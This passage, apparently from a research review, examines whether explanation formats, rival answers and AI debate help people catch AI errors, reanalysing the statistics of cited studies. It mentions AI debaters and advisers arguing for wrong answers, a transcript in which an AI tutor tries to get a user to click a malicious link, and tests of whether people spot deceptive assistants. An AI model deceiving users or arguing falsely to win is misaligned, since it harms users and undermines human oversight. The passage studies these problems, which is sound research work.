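| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 57.5% | 62.6% |
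| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.5% | 69.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved discrimination, because only people who read them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. But by the paper's own figures, people who read a reasoning summary did so too. People who read the full trace also did, by a fifth of a percentage point, and their d′ was slightly higher than the two-sided group's.

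The effect of two-sided explanations also depends on what they are compared with. Compared with the answer alone, they raised d′ by 0.38 and did not change the threshold, as a design that helps people detect errors should. Compared with one-sided explanations, they lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers and raised d′ by only 0.10. Adding opposing arguments to supporting ones therefore mostly made people more cautious, as in the fact-checking experiment.

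All these differences come from a few judgements. The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups imply that each group had 24 people, who made 96 judgements of right answers and 96 of wrong ones. The two-sided group accepted seven more right answers and seven fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. Each d′ in the table has a standard error of nearly 0.2, even if the judgements are independent.

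In the paper's appendix, a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems compares the two-sided group with each of the others. The odds of a correct judgement were lower for people who saw the answer alone than for the two-sided group (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.97, p = 0.032). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two-sided group and the one-sided, summary or trace groups. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017), but not significantly higher with any other display.

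Even the two significant results are doubtful. For the comparison with the answer alone, the appendix also gives the plain difference in accuracy, 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). The regression's interval is also surprisingly narrow for 192 judgements per group. An ordinary calculation that treats the judgements as independent gives an interval for the odds ratio of about 0.50 to 1.11, and allowing for repeated judgements by the same people would normally widen it. For the acceptance of wrong answers, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.12, whereas the paper reports 0.017.

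Even taken at face value, neither result shows that two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones better than other explanations do. The difference from one-sided explanations on wrong answers could reflect a change in how readily people accept answers in general, and the appendix includes no test of whether the display affected judgments of right and wrong answers differently.

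Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also said whether they knew the solution immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The next table gives their accuracy, with false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) in brackets.

| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
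| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |

Two-sided explanations did best among people who thought they might be able to solve the problem, possibly because these readers know enough to follow an objection but have not settled on an answer. Among people who could not solve the problem, the full trace gave higher accuracy and lower false trust.

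People who said they knew the answer did worst with two-sided explanations, perhaps because reading a list of possible mistakes led some of them to abandon a correct judgement. But some of these groups may contain only one or two dozen judgements, since percentages such as 61.5 and 76.9 fit group sizes that are multiples of 13. The answer-only figures of around 47% are also slightly worse than guessing, which makes every explanation look better by comparison.

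Participants said that two-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 72.4% of cases, compared with 83.0% for one-sided explanations, 64.0% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. With traces, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful (55.8% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose trace they found helpful. With two-sided explanations, they judged answers more accurately when they found the explanation helpful (64.0% correct) than when they did not (50.9%).

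If the AI were right 80% of the time, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would lead people to reject about two more wrong answers out of 100 and about five more right ones. Two-sided explanations would help people judge more answers correctly only if the AI were right less than about 64% of the time, close to the AI's 60% accuracy in the fact-checking experiment. A user who considers accepting a wrong answer three times as bad as rejecting a right one would prefer two-sided explanations in either experiment, even at these higher levels of AI accuracy. But such a user could instead be more suspicious of one-sided explanations.

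### A larger test with conversation

The closest thing to a replication is an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Its 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each question's two possible answers were. Half of them then read model-written arguments for both answers. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 freely before giving a final estimate. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Its direct answer was correct on three of the four questions.

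People who read the arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The arguments had no significant effect on how much people's accuracy improved over their initial estimates (p = 0.43), but they made people move less towards the model's answer. With the average shift, someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would have ended at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

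The researchers also tested whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. This gap roughly measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the arguments had no significant effect on it (p = 0.48). The result again looks more like a shift towards caution than better judgement.

When the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This analysis was exploratory, though, and the result may partly reflect how they scored accuracy. They counted a final estimate as correct if the person gave the right answer more than a 50% chance. In general, people moved further towards the model's right answers than towards its wrong ones. If the arguments reduced both shifts equally,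 many people could stay below 50% for the wrong answers and still rise above it for the right ones.

The arguments also worsened participants' Brier scores, which penalize confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. The average score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them, where lower is better. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the model being right three times out of four, so the group without arguments benefited from trusting it more.

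The conversations make it harder to isolate the arguments' effect. In 72 cases, participants answered correctly although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the right answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both.

Researchers who use AI models as judges have tried a similar format, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls double consultancy. The judge reads two opposing cases together, and neither side can rebut the other. In a preliminary test on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared giving the judge one such case with giving it two. Adding the second case made no detectable difference for a larger judge model and made a smaller one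 significantly worse. However, each advocate defended an answer it had produced independently, so the two could end up on the same side. The result is weak evidence about how people judge opposing arguments. Formats in which the sides respond to each other over several turns may work differently.

### What readers go by

Si and colleagues asked participants to explain each judgement. With two-sided explanations, the most common reason (41.8% of those given) was that one side made the stronger case. One participant wrote that the refutation "seems more logically sound", and another that the supporting side was "trying too hard to make the claim true". In a further 26.9% of the reasons, participants said that both sides pointed to the same verdict.

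Judging an answer by the strength of the arguments for and against it works if the model argues less convincingly for false conclusions and readers can see the difference. Some older models had this weakness. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who consulted a single adviser were right 80% of the time with an AI adviser and 74% with a human one. The paper attributes this gap at least partly to the AI being much worse at arguing convincingly for the wrong answer. If so, two-sided explanations could become less informative as models get better at arguing.

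More recent experiments suggest that readers often can't rely on a difference in strength between the arguments. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. An answer's average rating rose when people saw model-written arguments for it and fell when they saw arguments against it, even though most people have the knowledge to judge such questions themselves.

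Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had models argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in conversations of up to five minutes. The researchers designed the questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, so that people would often get them wrong. Across four experiments, they found only limited evidence that arguing for the truth was an advantage. It helped only when participants had already been very confident in their own answer. Each participant heard just one side, so the experiments do not show how people would judge the two sides if they heard both. They do suggest that for readers who start out unsure, and so most need help, a false case is often about as persuasive as a true one.

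Points on which both arguments agree can also help people judge a claim. One false claim concerned "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. Participants noticed that both of ChatGPT's arguments mentioned more than one sled, and correctly rejected the claim. In several other cases, ChatGPT called a claim true when told to argue against it, or false when told to argue for it.

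Agreement of this kind in effect reveals the verdict the researchers had hidden. It is useful when the model is right, but a reader who relies on it will also accept the model's wrong answers. It also depends on the model failing to do what the prompt asked, so a model that always produces a competent opposing case gives this clue less often.

Contradictions within a single argument can also help readers detect a wrong answer. When participants correctly rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, 40.7% of their reasons mentioned that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that confirmed it. Two-sided explanations give readers more text in which to find such contradictions, but a contradiction between the two sides doesn't help them judge the answer, because the two sides were prompted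 to reach opposite conclusions.

Tying arguments to specific evidence may therefore matter more than presenting both sides. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. People who read these one-sided explanations did not rely more on wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that focusing on the evidence makes inconsistencies and bad arguments easier to spot, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. In the Joe Torre case, both arguments cited Wikipedia without showing the passage that gave his rank. One line from that passage would have been enough for a reader to choose between them.

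## Does it help to set the AI's answer beside a rival answer?

Arguments against an AI's answer can leave people without a better one. If a question has seven possible answers, someone who rejects the AI's choice still has six others to consider. Naming a rival answer narrows the choice and gives the reader something to compare with the AI's answer. How much this helps people catch errors depends largely on whether the rival is right when the AI is wrong.

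### Why A rather than B?

A contrastive explanation explains why the answer is A rather than an alternative, B, called the foil. Suppose an AI recommends medication A to a doctor who had medication B in mind. A one-sided explanation would list everything in favour of A. A contrastive one might be that treatment with B is shorter, but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs. It leaves out whatever the two medications have in common, so it can be brief and still address the doctor's doubt.

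This works only if B is what the doctor had in mind. Many systems use the model's second choice as the foil, which may be an option the user never considered. Asking for the user's answer first would solve this, but people tend to dislike getting AI advice after they have decided. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues therefore predicted the foil from other people's choices.

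Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, and the screen also shows that many people would choose resistance training. The explanation starts with the point that resistance training may build more muscle, followed by the point that pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided version also covers the intensity of pilates and Natalie's liking for indoor groups.

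To predict the foil, the researchers had 20 crowd workers make 100 choices without AI. From these choices they estimated how much weight laypeople give to intensity, goals and preferences, and used the weights to score every exercise. The foil was the highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's choice. They estimated a second set of weights from an expert's rankings, and used it to determine the correct answer and how one exercise was better than the other. GPT-4 turned these differences into text. The predicted foil matched the expert model's second choice about 63% of the time, so using that second choice instead would have changed the foil in over a third of cases.

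In the main experiment, 628 people did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of the displays (or with no AI), then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. One group saw the AI's answer contrasted with a randomly chosen alternative. Another group answered first, then saw the AI's answer contrasted with their own, or a one-sided explanation if they had agreed with the AI.

| Display | Correct afterwards, without AI | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
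|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own answer | 43% | 59% |

The middle column shows learning. People who had seen the predicted foil later answered about 0.4 more questions correctly out of five than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The evidence that predicting the foil helped is weaker. The advantage over a random foil was borderline (p = 0.09), and a contrast with the user's own answer, which needs no prediction, was not significantly better than one-sided explanations.

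Accuracy during the 14 tasks hardly differed between explanations. It was 58% with one-sided explanations, 56% with the predicted foil and 57% with the user's own answer as the foil. People without AI scored 31%, and the AI alone scored 71%.

None of the contrasts significantly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the correct exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same questions. If that 14% holds for each display, people would have accepted roughly 76% of correct suggestions with one-sided explanations and 73% with the predicted foil. d′ would then be between 0.4 and 0.5 for both, so although people learned something about exercise from the contrast, they did not get noticeably better at judging the AI's suggestions.

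The design gave the foil little chance to expose errors, though. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and Buçinca and colleagues note that it was worse than the AI's answer. Participants who compared the two carefully would therefore favour the AI's mistake. The AI's wrong suggestion was also the exercise laypeople were most likely to choose, so some participants would have picked it without any AI. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the foil is the right answer.

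Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to choose the rival answer, or foil, if they had been shown it. They chose random and predicted foils at similar rates, so a foil may attract people simply because it is on the screen. People who reject a wrong AI answer may therefore choose a foil that is also wrong.

People who learn more about a subject might catch more errors later, but Buçinca and colleagues tested participants right after the tasks and used factually correct explanations. They recommend showing contrastive explanations when the AI is confident in its answer. That makes sense for teaching, but it would leave users just as exposed to mistakes the AI makes when it is confident.

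### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that contrastive explanations are still a form of persuasion, because they give evidence for the AI's answer and against the alternatives, but not evidence against the AI's answer or for the alternatives. He imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise.

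In Miller's proposal, "evaluative AI", the system makes no recommendation, though it may rule out unlikely options. Users choose a hypothesis and see the evidence for and against it. In his example, a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the system narrows these to three. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the other two categories in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

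Unlike a two-sided explanation, this design lets the user choose which of several answers to see arguments for. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of the proposal with house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and the quality of its construction, and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The system measured how strongly each feature supported a price category with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

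weight = log [P(feature | category) / P(feature | other categories)]

A positive weight supports the category and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 40% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 10% of the others. Excellent construction then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.39, for the "high" category. If the house is also of an age found in 15% of high-priced houses and 45% of the others, that adds log (1/3), or about −1.10. If the initial chance of a high price is one in three, the two weights together raise the odds from 1:2 to 2:3, a probability of 40%. The calculation assumes that the features are independent.

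One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence about all three categories but no prediction. The third group made better decisions than the first, as measured by the Brier score, and followed wrong predictions less often, but it also rejected slightly more right ones. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a later test of the same idea, reports that this improvement took participants no extra time.

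Users may have accepted fewer wrong predictions and rejected more right ones simply because they were less willing to accept any prediction. The better Brier scores suggest that this wasn't the only reason, but those scores also depend on how often the AI was wrong. The prediction also wasn't completely hidden. The model had learned from equal numbers of houses in each category, so it predicted the category with the largest total weight, which users could find by adding up the evidence. Removing the stated prediction may therefore have made it harder, but not impossible, to defer to the AI.

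The evidence also comes from the same model as the prediction, so if the model has learned something false about old houses, its evidence for all three categories will be distorted. Le and colleagues found that participants who saw all three sets of evidence relied more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge. This helps when the evidence is sound, but people would need their background knowledge to notice when it isn't.

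*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* also gave people evidence for and against each option without a recommendation, but found no significant improvement in their decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He also expected the approach to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and proposed it mainly for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore.

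Le and colleagues showed the evidence for every category at once, so their experiment did not test Miller's idea that users should control which hypotheses they explore. This omission matters little with three price ranges, but it matters more with dozens of possible diagnoses, because a user who never thinks of the right one will not ask for the evidence about it unless the system lists it.

### Showing the AI's two likeliest answers

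A simpler design shows the model's two leading answers and gives a reason for each. Bansal and colleagues found that this did no better than showing a confidence score. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions where the model was unsure.

The questions came from tests of general knowledge, science, reasoning and reading long stories, and from transcripts in which an AI assistant may have been deceiving someone. For each question, the researchers sampled 20 answers from GPT-5-mini and took the most common one as its answer. They selected the questions with the lowest confidence in each set and reported results for 122 of them. All participants could search the web. Those who saw two candidate answers were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for those who worked without them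 and 37.7% for the AI alone.

These figures score each person separately. When the researchers instead scored the majority answer of up to three people, the gain was much smaller, from 35.2% (43 of 122 correct) to 38.5% (47 correct). The AI alone got 46 correct. Nobody in the experiment saw just one candidate with its explanation, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the second candidate.

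| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy with two candidates | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) | 5.3 points (p = 0.213) |
| Participants who adopted a suggestion | 77% | 61% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing two candidate answers helped people adopt right answers but did not help them correct wrong ones. The results point in that direction, but the two gains do not differ significantly. The 12-point gap between them has a standard error of about 7 even if every response is independent (p ≈ 0.09), and they are not fully independent because several people answered each question.

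People also did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have done without it. One-sided explanations often make people worse on such questions, so this result modestly favours showing two candidates. But more than three in four responses to those questions were still wrong, so people did not reliably detect the AI's errors.

"AI wrong" in this table means that the model's most common answer was wrong. The second candidate could still be right, which is presumably why 22.0% of participants who adopted a suggestion on these questions answered correctly. Participants who rejected the suggestions did slightly better, at 28.9%. People could miss the right answer even when it was shown to them. Xu and colleagues read individual questions and found that participants seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second.

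When both answers are wrong, comparing them can only show which is more plausible, and the weaker one may make the other look better than it would alone. Because both come from the same model, they may also share a mistake. For example, a model that has confused two treaties may offer two possible years for the wrong one. A user who carefully works out which year fits that treaty better will still have the wrong answer.

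Xu and colleagues counted 15 questions on which they judged both suggestions wrong and people were led away from the right answer. On 18 others, most people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions, often because one was close to the truth and easy to fix. These counts are somewhat doubtful because five of the 33 questions asked only whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious, and two different answers to a yes-or-no question cannot both be wrong.

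When the AI's first answer is right, a second one is usually a distraction. Suppose the first answer is right 80% of the time and the second is right in half of the remaining cases. One of the two is then right 90% of the time. A person who always picks one of them has to choose correctly in 89% of those cases to match someone who accepts every first answer. If the first answer is right only 40% of the time, and the second is again right in half of the rest, the person has to choose correctly in only 57% of the cases where one of the two is right. It therefore makes sense to show two answers only when the model is unsure, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

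Candidate answers seemed to help most when they made an answer easier to check. On questions about long stories, individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, apparently because the candidates gave people something specific to look for in the text. This was still below the AI's accuracy alone, 62.5%, and these figures come from only 16 questions.

The same paper tested a method that divides the work between the AI and people instead of offering rival answers. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them, people helped with those on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the results into a final answer. According to the paper's introduction, this improved human accuracy, but its detailed results show 26.3% accuracy for individual responses, slightly below the 28.4% for people working without assistance.

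The effect varied widely by type of question. By majority vote, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on the long stories and from 45% to 55% on factual questions that required searching, but it fell from 50% to 8.3% on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was zero on the 17 questions about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People who work only on the parts of a problem that the AI has picked out may not notice what it missed.

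### When repeated answers disagree

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a system can also get a rival answer by asking again. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) first compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses. Some pairs had different main answers, and others had the same main answer with different or extra details. The most common difference was in wording alone. Users who compare two responses therefore have to work out which differences matter.

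In the main experiment, 252 people read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, each with details supporting its answer. In a pilot study, only about one in five people knew or guessed the correct answer.

Inconsistent passages lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their scores on three comprehension questions. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three. The researchers estimated that two passages would help comprehension more as the AI became more accurate, whereas three passages would harm comprehension.

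People evidently take disagreement as a sign that the AI is unreliable. This is reasonable, because two passages that name different countries cannot both be right. But the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and people who trust the AI less could also doubt its right answers. Understanding the passages is a step towards judging them, but an experiment with a single question cannot show whether people would get better at telling right answers from wrong ones in general.

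Agreement can also mislead, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Xu and colleagues collected 20 answers per question. Given one of their low-confidence questions that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the model's answers agreed more on the right one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the questions about deception, the figure was 51%, although only 30 of those questions had repeated answers to compare. Seeing several matching verdicts that an assistant was behaving innocently would have given a user almost no more reason to believe them than seeing one.

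## Do AI debates and AI critics help people find errors?

Two-sided explanations and rival answers leave all the checking to the reader. If the argument for a wrong answer contains a false statement, the opposing text may not point it out. In an AI debate, two models defend opposing answers, and each can read the other's argument, challenge it and quote evidence against it. A person then judges which answer is right.

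Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this format in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. It relies on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. In the Joe Torre case, for example, the model that gave the correct rank could have quoted Wikipedia, and the other model would have had no good reply.

Debate helps only if the judge can recognise a correct refutation. A quoted line can settle a dispute about a baseball ranking, but if two models disagree about whether the fourth step of a proof is wrong, a judge who can't follow the proof is no better off. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes earlier debates between people about physics puzzles, in which the dishonest side could make arguments so long that neither debater could say which step was wrong, although both knew that one step was.

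In most of these experiments, judges choose between two answers, each defended by a debater. A general willingness to accept what AI says doesn't favour either answer, so judges' accuracy mainly reflects how well they can tell the right answer from the wrong one.

### Debates about a story

The best-known experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The researchers kept two options for each question, the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

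The first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used professional writers as debaters. Each writer argued for an assigned answer to a question about a story in up to 500 characters and selected supporting passages, without replying to the other writer. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. They answered some questions with only the story, some with the selected passages as well, and some with both the passages and the arguments.

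The same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The sixteen judges were chosen because they did well in a pilot. They had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement and could decline to answer.

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could not read the story, but the debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could show them short extracts, which the interface marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends one of the two answers and is wrong half the time. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or adviser.

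*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive one. Software checked every quotation against the hidden story, and the researchers told judges to trust only quotations that matched. The 21 judges saw three rounds of debate, with up to 900 words in total.

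| Experiment | What judges saw of the story | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison | Time or length, debate against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, human writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% (passages only) | Median 57 against 54 seconds |
| Two turns, human writers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% (passages only) | Same limit for both |
| Open-ended, human debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74% (one adviser) | 2.7 against 4.0 rounds |
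| Open-ended, GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% (one adviser) | 3.8 against 4.2 rounds |
| Three rounds, GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% (one adviser) | Three rounds for both |

The ranges in the first row cover different types of question. Judges given only the story answered 63–70% of these questions correctly, so the selected passages helped, but adding arguments did not help further. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although the arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

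Rebuttals did not help either. In the two-turn experiment, 20.4% of answers were wrong after the opening arguments and 20.7% after the rebuttals. Changing the judges' rewards had more effect. When Parrish and colleagues rewarded judges in a way that favored answering only if they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers after the rebuttals fell to 13.3%, but the share of right answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. Judges became more cautious, much as they would with a stricter threshold for accepting answers.

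When the story was hidden from judges, they did better with human debates than with human consultancy (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. GPT-4's debates had no such advantage. Its debaters often repeated quotations, and judges rated them worse at engaging with the other side.

The study also scored judges on the probability they assigned to the right answer, with a small penalty for every extra round. A judge who said 50:50 at the outset would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 with human debates and −1.20 with GPT-4 debates. The penalty for rounds explains at most about 0.2 points of the loss with GPT-4 debates, so most of that loss came from the probabilities judges assigned, including some confident mistakes.

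When judges of human debates chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could rebut the other. In consultancy, the main cause of errors was the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which occurred in 52% of them.

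Khan and colleagues found an advantage for AI debates, both when judges read a finished exchange (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate. Judges who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. The project's 6,476 judgements took over a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes each on average, but this includes other formats and earlier rounds of testing.

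### Why the later debates did better

The earlier judges could look for the answer in the story, so they needed the debaters less. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also offers its longer debates and the judges' chance to ask questions as explanations. Questions were probably not decisive, since they made no difference in Khan and colleagues' debates. Length may not have been decisive either, since AI judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did equally well with one-turn and two-turn debates, though people might respond differently.

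The experiments also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues gave the comparison group passages from the story too, so they measured what arguments add to evidence. The later experiments compared a debate with a single adviser, and both conditions included arguments and quotations. Neither of these later experiments tested human judges with the quotations alone.

When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges, the judges were least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Arguments made the wrong answer easier to defend. This fits the one-turn experiment, in which evidence helped people and arguments did not. The later studies therefore don't show that debate works better than well-chosen evidence.

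Khan and colleagues also report that people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw a debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) warns that such a baseline is weak. A debate gives judges information from the hidden text, so they might improve even if the exchange itself were useless.

Consultancy is a fairer comparison, but it gives the judge a harder task. With one adviser, the judge has to decide whether a single case is convincing enough to accept. With two debaters, the judge only has to decide which case is more convincing. Signal detection theory gives the expected accuracy for each task:

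one case, with the best threshold: Φ(d′ / 2)

two opposing cases: Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ, the reverse of z, turns a number of standard deviations back into a percentage. An accuracy of 74% with one adviser corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, which would give 82% with two opposing cases and no rebuttals. The human debates reached 84%. In Khan and colleagues' study, the 78% with one adviser would become 86%, and the debates reached 88%. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the two cases are independent and each as informative as the adviser's, but it suggests that much of the debates' advantage over a single adviser could come from hearing both sides.

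AI judges show a similar pattern in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. On easy questions, they were right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with two opposing cases and no rebuttals, and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over one adviser on both easy and hard questions, but rebuttals contributed only 0.3 points of that gain on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones.

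Consultancy is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary chatbot, because the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model with access to the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. A user who accepted that model's answers would probably have done at least as well as the people who judged debates. Debate is more useful when there is reason to doubt that the AI will give the most accurate answer it can.

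### Debates without a hidden text

Most users can look up at least some of the evidence, and the AI often has no private document to quote from. Two more recent studies tested debate on tasks that didn't rely on stories hidden from the judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with differing prior beliefs judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy with debate was 70.1%. Claims that people have strong beliefs about are a harder test of debate than the stories, about which judges usually had no opinion.

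Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. They balanced the groups so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns of up to 100 words each, and neither had sources that the participants lacked.

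In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser (consultancy), accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while people's confidence increased. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But the debate group started 10 points lower, and the final 9-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give that difference a standard error of nearly 8 points.

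The debate group's final accuracy is also not clearly better than guessing, since the 95% interval for its 92 people runs from about 47% to 68%. If the debates had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, roughly half of the observed gain.

Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it, one with other people and one with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, although neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. Because accuracy rose in all three groups, debate probably helps a little even without a hidden text. Discussing the debate with other people did not raise accuracy further.

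High confidence was also a weaker sign of accuracy than it had been for the stories. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues' finished debates. The topics, judges and debaters all differed, so hidden text and checked quotations may not explain the whole gap. But the newer study had no system for verifying debaters' quotations, and a judge who reads two conflicting accounts of aviation policy may be unable to tell which is invented.

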